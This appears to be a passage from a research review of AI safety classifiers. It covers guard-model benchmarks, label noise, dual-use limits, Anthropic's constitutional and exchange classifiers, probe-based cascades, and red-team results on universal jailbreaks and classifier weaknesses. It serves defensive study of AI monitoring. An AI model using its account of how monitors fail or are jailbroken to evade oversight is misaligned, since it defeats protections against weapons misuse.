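GLiGuard, the 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, looks like strong evidence that a classifier doesn't need a capable base model. Its average F1 on four sets of answers was 82.7, compared with 84.1 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 70.8 for Llama Guard 4 12B and 66.5 for ShieldGemma 27B. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training and specialisation matter more than scale.

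That average depends heavily on one test:

| Model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 |

SafeRLHF is the set where teams report different scores (Liu, Miao and colleagues report 82.0 for Qwen3Guard 8B). Without it, GLiGuard averages 82.1 and Qwen3Guard 88.6, so the gap between them grows from 1.4 points to 6.5.

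On XSTest, which tests alarming words used harmlessly, GLiGuard scored 20 points below WildGuard, even though it learned from WildGuard's training data. The two differ in architecture as well as size, but we would expect this result if a very small model relies more on individual words. Zaratiana and colleagues list GLiGuard's sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to fix. So a small encoder can be good at recognising ordinary harmful content and still be unable to distinguish it from the harmless text that most resembles it, which is the text that matters at a 1% FPR.

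Jeon and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC recommend their own encoders only as a first filter before a more expensive model. On a test of 42,899 answers from four frontier models, their 0.15-billion-parameter encoder had an F1 of 54.7, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 4. The best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions from the industry benchmark AILuminate, reached 76.7. It had an advantage because part of the test also came from AILuminate.

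### What happens when only the training changes

If a classifier improves while its base model stays the same, the errors that disappeared can't have been due to a fixed limit of that base model. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) give a clear example in *Safety Through Reasoning*. At NVIDIA, they trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways on WildGuardMix, a large set of labelled prompts and answers. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote explanations of the correct labels to train the versions that reason. One version learned to classify both with and without reasoning. Half of its training examples contained reasoning and half only labels, and a marker at the start of each example showed which mode to use.

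| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | F1 on answers | F1 on unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| Labels only | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Both modes, then answering at once | 84.4 | 85.5 |
| Both modes, then reasoning first | 84.2 | 86.8 |
| Reasoning only, then reasoning first | 83.6 | 87.8 |

Training on labels added 8.8 points on answers, far more than any gain from model size in the Qwen3Guard or GuardReasoner families. Adding reasoning to the training gained another 1.3 points, even though the trained model answered without reasoning first. The reasoning results typically varied by less than 0.5 points between runs, so this small second gain is probably real.

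The model also needed few examples. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained it for 50 passes over 500 examples with reasoning, and let it reason at test time, it scored 81.6 on answers. Its improvement was more than three quarters of what the full training set gave. The base model probably already represented most of the relevant distinctions, and training showed it which ones determined the labels, since 500 examples can hardly teach a model what fraud, malware and self-harm are.

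The second column shows the opposite problem, a boundary that training has put in the wrong place. WildGuard's training made it better at one policy but less able to follow another. The policies in those tests can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. WildGuard, which doesn't read a policy as part of its input, scored 68.8 on them, ten points below Llama 3.1 8B with no safety training. On ordinary answers, WildGuard scored nearly ten points higher than that same model.

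### How DT-Guard uses reasoning only in training

DT-Guard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, takes the idea of learning from reasoning furthest. Liu, Miao and colleagues built it on Qwen3-4B and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learns to give three labels in order: the intent behind the text (normal, risky or attack), the category of harm, and the safety verdict. For borderline items it always sees written reasoning too. For the rest it sees reasoning about half of the time.
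2. The model then judges each training item three times. If it is wrong every time, the team trains it further on that item with the reasoning included.
3. If it is right once or twice out of three, the team pairs its correct outputs with its incorrect ones and trains it to prefer the correct ones.

In use, DT-Guard writes only the three labels. The intent and category still come before the verdict and could influence it, but they are a few words instead of a few hundred tokens.

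Each row below uses the same base model, and none of the versions writes reasoning at test time:

| Version | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|
| Safety and category labels only | 84.7 |
| With intent labels | 84.8 |
| With intent labels and reasoning in every example | 82.4 |
| With intent labels and reasoning in half of the examples | 83.9 |
| With reasoning in all borderline examples and half of the others | 86.0 |
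| After extra training on consistent failures | 86.3 |
| After preference training on unstable items | 87.0 |

The final model is slightly better than Qwen3Guard 8B, which scored 86.3 on the same tests. Half a point of that score came from Qwen3Guard's larger size. Training with reasoning in every example made the classifier worse, probably because it learned to depend on text that it couldn't write at test time. Even the half-and-half mixture did worse than labels alone, although a similar mixture had helped in NVIDIA's experiment. The NVIDIA team used a marker for each mode, which may explain the difference, but the base models and data also differed. The differences between neighbouring rows are small and no training runs were repeated, so I would not put much weight on their order.

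The two teams also treat a model's failures differently. Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four verdicts per training item and gave extra weight to items the model got right two or three times. They left out items it nearly always got wrong, since those may have wrong labels. This improved performance by about half a percent. Liu, Miao and colleagues train on consistent failures, but only after checking the labels.

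Qwen3-4B can score at least 87.0 on these tests, so a version that scores 84.7 has not reached the base model's limit. The gain from 84.7 to 87.0 doesn't show how much higher that limit is, or whether the remaining errors come from the model, the labels or the text. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the training data and the tests. None of these studies reports recall at 1% FPR by training method. The nearest evidence is the eight-point gain that Chegini and colleagues got from fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, which left most of the problem unsolved.

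### Does the score hide what the model knows?

General models sometimes respond to a prompt in a way that contradicts their own classification of it. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and separately to respond to them. On about 30% of the prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered one that it classified as harmful or refused one that it classified as benign. Mistral Large did so on more than half. A model's refusals are therefore a poor measure of what it can detect, and a one-word verdict might be too.

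CoLaGuard tests whether a little more computation before the verdict would help. Sai and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning, using GuardReasoner's data. Then, in stages, they deleted one step of the written reasoning at a time and put a "latent" step in its place. In a latent step the model produces no word. Its internal state goes back in as the next input, blended with an average of the tokens it was most likely to write:

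next input = α × internal state + (1 − α) × average of likely tokens

The team lowered α from 1 to 0.6 during training. A small added network adjusts the result to look more like ordinary input. After the last stage, the model takes six latent steps and then gives its labels.

CoLaGuard scored 83.3 on classifying answers, compared with 83.1 for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per item, while GuardReasoner took 4,408. Llama Guard 3, which gives its verdict immediately, took 111 milliseconds.

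Sai and colleagues tested whether the latent steps mattered by running the same trained model with fewer of them. Average F1 on prompts and answers rose steadily from 80.9 with no steps to 83.8 with all six. This suggests that the model uses the extra computation, but the gain probably overstates the benefit, because a model trained to take six steps is at a disadvantage without them. The study lacks a comparison with the same base model trained only on labels. Na made that comparison for written reasoning and found no measurable benefit at 1 billion parameters.

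In other cases only the threshold is wrong. Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders on the majority vote of seven automated judges, once with all the examples and once with only those on which the judges largely agreed. They then tested both on answers with little dispute:

| Encoder | Training examples | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15B | All | 95.6% | 68.8% | 80.0 | 0.930 |
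| 0.15B | Agreed only | 90.0% | 81.0% | 85.3 | 0.883 |
| 0.4B | All | 98.4% | 75.0% | 85.1 | 0.960 |
| 0.4B | Agreed only | 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.0 | 0.922 |

Cleaner training labels raised F1 as much as a larger model did, and Jeon and colleagues see noisy labels as a main limit on their encoders. The last column, which covers all thresholds, suggests otherwise, because both encoders did better on it when trained on all the examples. Filtering seems to have made the encoders flag more answers without making them better at ranking unsafe answers above safe ones. A lower threshold on the unfiltered version might have raised F1 as much or more. The larger encoder was better on both measures, so size did improve the ranking here.

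This difference matters when a classifier must operate at a low false-positive rate, because recall at 1% FPR depends only on how the classifier ranks the cases. A poor readout could explain low recall at that rate only if the model's internal state separated the cases better than its verdict does. A linear probe is the direct way to check this.

### How wrong labels limit the measured recall

A classifier that makes no mistakes can still appear to fail at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a test has 10,000 answers labelled safe and 1,000 labelled unsafe, and 2% of the "safe" labels are wrong. A perfect classifier scores every truly unsafe answer above every truly safe one, but it has no basis for ranking the unsafe answers against each other, so their order is random.

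At 1% FPR, the judge may flag 100 of the answers labelled safe. The 200 unsafe answers mislabelled as safe score highest in that group, so the threshold has to exclude half of them. Their scores are randomly mixed with those of the 1,000 correctly labelled unsafe answers, so the threshold also excludes about half of those, and the judge's measured recall is about 50%.

More generally, for a judge of this kind:

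highest measurable recall = allowed FPR / share of "safe" labels that are wrong

A perfect judge's recall is limited to the false positive rate (FPR) divided by the share of "safe" labels that are wrong (or 100%, if that is smaller). At 1% FPR, recall is limited to 25% if 4% of those labels are wrong and to 10% if 10% are wrong. Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an average recall of 40% at 1% FPR without reasoning. A perfect judge would score the same if 2.5% of the "safe" labels were wrong.

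That doesn't mean the model is nearly perfect. The formula assumes a random order among unsafe answers, but classifiers tend to score blatant cases above marginal ones. If the mislabelled answers are mostly marginal, they fall below the threshold first and affect the result less. Still, labelling error rates of a few percent are plausible for these datasets.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected an average of 3.34 annotations per question-answer pair in their larger set, and the crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. If this is the chance that two workers agree, and each makes independent errors at the same rate, each worker is wrong about 10% of the time. A majority of three would then be wrong about 3% of the time, which is already more than in the worked example. Real errors cluster on ambiguous items, where a majority vote helps less.

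Other datasets show similar or worse disagreement:

- *WildGuardMix.* When annotators relabelled prompts from this set for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they agreed with the original label on 72.5%. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These were prompts, not answers, and the disagreement was worse for adversarial ones.
- *Helpful and Harmless*, a set of conversations from Anthropic. Two rounds of annotation for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) sorted 400 items into harmful, unhelpful and acceptable. The totals were almost the same, with 162 and 170 harmful items, but agreement on individual items had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
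- *DT-Guard's raw data.* Liu, Miao and colleagues checked 1.9 million labelled samples, about half of them answers, with a language model and human experts. They discarded 41.5%. Not all of these had wrong labels, since the team also dropped items when the experts rejected the model's new label.

The WildGuardMix figures can't be used directly as an error rate for test labels. If 15% of "safe" labels were wrong and unsafe prompts were ranked in random order among themselves, no classifier could exceed 7% recall at 1% FPR, but Chegini and colleagues' model reached 60.2% on WildGuardTest's prompts. Either the test labels are much more accurate than those in the relabelled sample, or the disputed prompts mostly get lower scores than the obviously unsafe ones. The new annotators may also have applied a different policy, in which case neither set of labels would be wrong.

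### When the policy decides the answer

A judge's instructions can affect its verdicts far more than the choice of model does. Jeon and colleagues' seven judges agreed only weakly overall, with a kappa of 0.23. Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but one received a general request to judge safety and the other used the scoring rubric of the StrongReject benchmark. Their kappa was 0.033, barely above chance. Two other judges ran on different models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with instructions that led to similar judgements, and their kappa was 0.668.

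The paper's test labels are also doubtful. Jeon and colleagues write that each answer was given the same label as its prompt, which would make a refusal of a harmful request count as harmful. Yet their precision and recall figures imply that only about 4.8% of the answers counted as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with a test built largely from harmful requests. The comparison between encoders and judges on the full test is therefore less certain than the test's size suggests.

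Clear policies and clear cases seem to make the task much easier. On the unambiguous BELLS-O answers, Qwen3Guard 8B had a recall of 95.8% and no false alarms. That gives an F1 of about 98, compared with an average of 86.3 on seven public sets of answers. Ambiguity plausibly explains much of the difference, though BELLS-O may also be easier because its answers are synthetic and direct.

Even the remaining errors on BELLS-O look partly like differences in policy. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 42 of the 1,000 harmful answers. Sixteen of these were in one category, which covers academic cheating, plagiarism, fake credentials and spam, and many people would not call help with plagiarism a safety problem. The model missed no harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

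Disputed labels probably do more harm in tests than in training. Na deliberately added wrong labels to LeanGuard's training data, and the small encoder remained robust. Jeon and colleagues' encoders also ranked answers better when their training data included the disputed examples. A model can average out scattered errors over many thousands of training examples, but a few dozen wrong labels among the highest scores determine the result of a test at 1% FPR. An operator who wants to know whether a classifier is at its limit should therefore start by having several people relabel the highest-scoring "safe" items under the policy the classifier will enforce.

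### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Neither better labels nor a more capable base model can help if the right verdict depends on something outside the text. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous to combine. Of these, 990 are patients, carers or pharmacists, and ten want to poison someone. All of them send the same words and get the same accurate answer, so a classifier must give all 1,000 exchanges the same score. Flagging every exchange would be wrong 99% of the time, and flagging none would miss the ten people who want to poison someone.

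Such questions are called dual-use, and they put a hard limit on recall. Suppose that 30% of harmful exchanges are identical to safe ones, and that these safe exchanges make up 2% of safe traffic. A classifier that flagged them would exceed a 1% FPR, so it has to let them all through, and its recall can't exceed 70% even if it is perfect on everything else.

Tests rarely measure how well classifiers judge requests whose intent is unclear. Waibl and colleagues accepted only prompts with clear intent, which is sensible for comparing products but excludes dual-use cases. Liu, Miao and colleagues use intent labels because requests on one sensitive subject can be educational, defensive or malicious. But DT-Guard has to infer the intent from the text, so the labels can help only where the wording reveals it. On answers, the labels added 0.1 points.

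A classifier can also lack information because it sees too little of the conversation. In part of Jeon and colleagues' test, the harmful purpose was spread over several messages, but the classifier read only the last question and answer. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful answers in these conversations, compared with 30.5% in single-message ones. The larger encoder missed 11.6% and 13.2% respectively, so much of the necessary information must have been in the final exchange. It also flagged almost three times as many answers overall as the smaller one, which accounts for some of the improvement. The seven judges agreed least on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.095. When the earlier messages matter, an exchange classifier that reads them can recover the missing information.

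Some errors on dual-use subjects are avoidable. A person could probably tell from the wording alone that some of the security questions Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged in Kramár and colleagues' tests were harmless. To separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, an operator could show reviewers the text alone, then with the user's history or stated profession. If the extra information changes their verdict, the classifier needed it too. If reviewers agree from the text alone and the classifier is wrong, the fault lies in its base model, training or score.

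An operator can also avoid the problem by judging what an answer contains, regardless of who asked for it. The answers to the pharmacist and the poisoner then get the same label, and the classifier can be right about both. But in setting the policy, the operator must then either refuse the pharmacist or help the poisoner.

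## Have fast classifiers reached deployable reliability anywhere?

The strongest case is a set of classifiers that Anthropic runs to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These classifiers write no reasoning, and the latest published version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which is low enough for Anthropic to block flagged answers outright. The share of misuse they miss is far less certain, and there seem to be no comparable results for a broader range of harms.

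### Training from a written list of rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for a version that covered only chemical weapons. The forbidden list covers activities such as obtaining and producing the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed list is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, common medicines and school experiments. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because other safeguards were meant to handle those.

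The team turned the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A model trained to answer everything wrote requests covering each category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software produced variants of each example, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it, so that the same content appeared in many forms.
4. The team added a pool of ordinary harmless exchanges and fine-tuned a Claude model on everything.

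Adding training data made from the allowed list improved jailbreak detection by over 40%, even though the training set already had a pool of harmless text. A classifier trained without safe text that resembles the forbidden kind probably gives some of that safe text high scores, which reduces detection at a strict threshold.

The output classifier scores the answer while it streams. After each token t, a scoring head gives a score s_t, the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Training compares a prediction at every position with the label y of the complete answer:

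loss = λ × L + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

Here L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, λ sets its weight, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction p_t moves away from the correct label. The prediction is a mixture of the current score and the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The maximum matches how the classifier is used, since one high score stops the answer even if later scores would be low. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects each update, so the team introduced it gradually.

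A streaming classifier could still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. In 1.17% of the attempts, the text a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful.

Streaming reduced accuracy somewhat. Classifiers that gave their verdict as the next token, as Llama Guard does, were more accurate than those with a scoring head. The team used the next-token method for prompts but a scoring head for answers, because it was simpler to run on streamed text.

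### The first results, from 2025

The prototype was very hard to break, but it refused too many requests to be deployed. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

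The team then expanded the allowed list, reset the thresholds, trained on more data and switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the prototype's constitution, the new method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. With the constitution that covered only chemical weapons, it refused 19 more of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7% and cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

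Sharma and colleagues compared this system with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which reasoned before its verdict. The small trained classifiers caught more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run than all three. The prompted versions had no special training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a well-trained small model can do without it.

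The same paper also has some of the better evidence that a base model's ability matters. The team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and recall at a fixed false positive rate rose consistently with size. Public guard models show a much weaker trend, perhaps partly because telling advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry seems to take more understanding than most content moderation does. The Haiku classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these harmless questions, although this was measured with detection fixed at only 20%.

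Classifiers trained from the pretrained model did better than those trained from the finished chat model. Sharma and colleagues think safety training had already taught the chat model a broader definition of harm, which conflicted with the narrow one in the constitution.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 design used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the answer. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks could get past both, partly because the second classifier couldn't see the prompt.

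Their replacement, the exchange classifier, reads the prompt first and then checks the answer against it in batches of tokens as the answer grows. It needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges. But the safeguards needed 50% more computing power than before, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers in place of a smaller one.

To measure the benefit, Anthropic again paid people to attack the systems. Each attacker tried to get answers to eight questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours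 to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

To compare the two systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This method needs no labels, but the refusal rate will be similar on a company's own traffic only if that traffic resembles WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, the rates were lower, at 0.073% for the older design and 0.038% for the exchange classifier.

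### How a cascade tolerates false alarms

The exchange classifier worked but took a lot of compute to run on everything, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time, and the user never notices it.

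If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share the paper reports, so a second stage that used less compute would save little.

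The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the chat model's own activations, which adds almost no computation. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

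The 5.5% figure also shows how inaccurate a first stage can afford to be. The final system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, so for every exchange that it refuses, the probe has passed on about 110. As a blocking classifier, the probe at this threshold would be intolerable. As a filter, it only has to avoid misses:

recall of the cascade = recall of stage one × recall of stage two on what it receives

If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the two-stage system catches 85.5%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their own attack examples, and applied the 0.1% limit on WildChat only to the second classifier.

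### Four systems compared

The paper gives these results for the four systems. Cost means the computing power that the safeguards need, relative to the older design:

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
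| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and credible. The ranking by robustness is much less certain because it depends on so few successful attacks. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is worse than the older design's measured rate. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time.

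There is stronger evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The three newer systems all do so, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 4% to 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they aren't, because one person may make thousands of similar ones. Anthropic also changed the conditions between rounds. For the last two systems, it raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions to practise on. Most of these changes should have made the newer systems easier to break, so they don't explain the improvement.

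### Why the older design has two refusal rates

The 2026 paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, and Anthropic's summary calls this an 87% drop. Yet the table gives the older design a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two figures describe different systems, measured in different ways:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| System | The 2025 classifiers | A later version of the same design, built for comparison |
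| Subject | Chemical weapons | All CBRN weapons |
| Threshold | Up to 0.5 points more refusals on long WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on single questions | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |
| Measured on | 5,000 sampled conversations | The first week of live traffic |
| Counts | Additional refusals | All refusals by the classifiers |

Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the stricter limit on refusals. The final system refused about a third less often than the later version of the older design (0.050% versus 0.073%), but the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less often than it did. The final system's main achievement is keeping refusals about as rare with a small fraction of the compute, probably while resisting attacks better.

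Even this comparison is rough, because the 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without acting on its scores, while the other rates come from the first week after each system went live. The systems also guarded different Claude models, with different users.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% establishes

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, harmful or not, and reports no review of how many flags were correct. The figure is therefore a flag rate rather than a measured false positive rate (FPR).

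The flag rate is still an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate, so this matters less for false alarms than it might seem. A month of traffic to a major chatbot is also far larger than any labelled test set. The result meets the rough 0.05% standard for blocking in long sessions.

But the average refusal rate can be far lower than the rate for the people most likely to trigger the classifier. The 2025 classifiers raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points but blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish this breakdown for the final system, although they mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

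Another example comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. A classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of GPQA's biology questions. Retraining it on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false-alarm rate on those questions to 21.5%. Few users ask such questions, so a company could repeatedly accept more false alarms on them in exchange for fewer successful attacks, with little change in its overall flag rate.

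### How much misuse gets through?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the recall of these classifiers on real attempts to build a weapon, and Anthropic may not know it either, since such attempts are presumably very rare.

The company has published substitutes. Before release, it tested a candidate system from May 2025 on several sets of biology questions, and counted how often the classifiers blocked either the question or the answer:

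| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Questions from an internal trial of planning an attack | 100% |
| 10,000 jailbreak variants of 25 harmful questions | 99.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks from earlier testing | 98.3% |

The first two rows don't measure recall, because both tests leave out the most dangerous material. Some of the unblocked questions may be ones the classifier should allow, and some of the blocked ones may be false alarms. The 99.7% is less precise than its 10,000 examples suggest, because they are variations on only 25 questions, made with transformations Anthropic already knew about.

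Human attackers are a harder test, and some have succeeded. Anthropic reports that in a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people got past the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that four got past all eight after an average of 50 hours of work. HackerOne, which ran the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that only one of the four winning teams had a fully universal jailbreak. A second had a borderline one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks.

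Attackers have found weaknesses in the later systems too. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort. They report no universal jailbreak of the final system and one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of attacks. Ten people working full-time would put in that many hours in about a month, so the result is more reassuring about lone amateurs than about a well-funded group.

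The number of vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts measures how much effort it takes to find the first one. It is also not a miss rate, because most attempts are failed experiments and someone who finds a method that works can reuse it until the company notices.

A successful jailbreak may still make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would struggle to use such a model for a long technical project. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

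Anthropic's standard allows for some failures. In May 2025 it expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. To keep those periods short, it also relies on other measures, such as rewards for reporting jailbreaks and fast retraining. By this standard, a classifier is reliable enough if it makes jailbreaks rare and short-lived, which is a more realistic goal than catching everything.

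### Why weapons are an easier subject than most

Weapons of mass destruction are an unusually favourable subject for a classifier. Experts can specify in some detail what it should block, which leaves less room for the disagreements over labels that affect general safety tests. Most traffic is also easy to classify correctly, because requests for a cover letter or a bug fix look nothing like weapons chemistry, and these easy requests dominate average accuracy.

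Missing a dangerous request can also do far more harm than refusing a harmless one. If one exchange in a million were a serious attempt to build a weapon, a system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges would refuse about 500 for each attempt it stopped. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but not to prevent most other harms.

Anthropic further narrowed what its classifiers have to catch. When it introduced these protections, it said they do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that are commonly available. They are meant to stop someone who needs dozens of good answers over weeks or months. The classifier has many chances to catch such a person, and one missed exchange does limited harm. In other areas, such as self-harm, a single bad answer can cause serious harm.

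These conditions explain much of why Anthropic can operate at a flag rate of 0.05%, while the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested on general harms caught only 40% of unsafe items at a 1% false positive rate. The base models and training data also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributes.

### Results in broader domains

Anthropic has since applied similar classifiers to broader subjects, with more false alarms. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The safeguards must therefore have intercepted more than a third of these harmless questions. Anthropic chose to be this strict, so the result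 reflects its policy on what to block more than the classifier's accuracy in applying that policy.

Cybersecurity is a better test because Anthropic wants to allow much of the subject. It is also a harder one because so much of the work is dual-use, and Anthropic says that whether work is legitimate or harmful often depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. After outside researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic retrained the classifier to block that technique in over 99% of cases, but the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

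Later versions improved. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The system card for the new model, Fable 5.1, says that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was more capable. These are all relative comparisons, and without a starting rate, a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 5% to 2% or from 0.05% to 0.02%.

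Other companies' figures don't show that fast classifiers are reliable enough to deploy. OpenAI's recall figure is for detecting biology as a topic, and the prompted Gemini classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged far too many harmless security questions to be used alone to decide what to block.

There seem to be no published production figures for self-harm like those for CBRN weapons. A self-harm classifier also lacks most of the advantages of a weapons classifier. Distressed users are much more common than weapon builders, a supportive answer and a dangerous one may share most of their vocabulary, and a wrongful block can hurt someone who was looking for help. A flag rate of 0.05% would also mean something different for self-harm, because if more than 0.05% of exchanges were unsafe, the classifier would be certain to miss some of them.

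In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The decision suggests that a safeguard reliable enough for one model may not be reliable enough for the next, because a more capable model makes every miss more dangerous. It doesn't show that the CBRN classifiers failed.

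## Can the monitored model's own activations do the job better?

Anthropic's latest production system screens every exchange with a linear probe, which uses the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. In tests on weapons-related jailbreaks, such a probe nearly matched a separately trained text classifier and added almost no computation. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. But simple probes can fail badly on unfamiliar input. One that Google tested missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

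### How a linear probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. These numbers carry whatever the model has worked out about the text so far, which may include whether it is dangerous. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

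z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The total, z, is called a logit. Suppose the three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b = −1. The logit is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score is 0.73.

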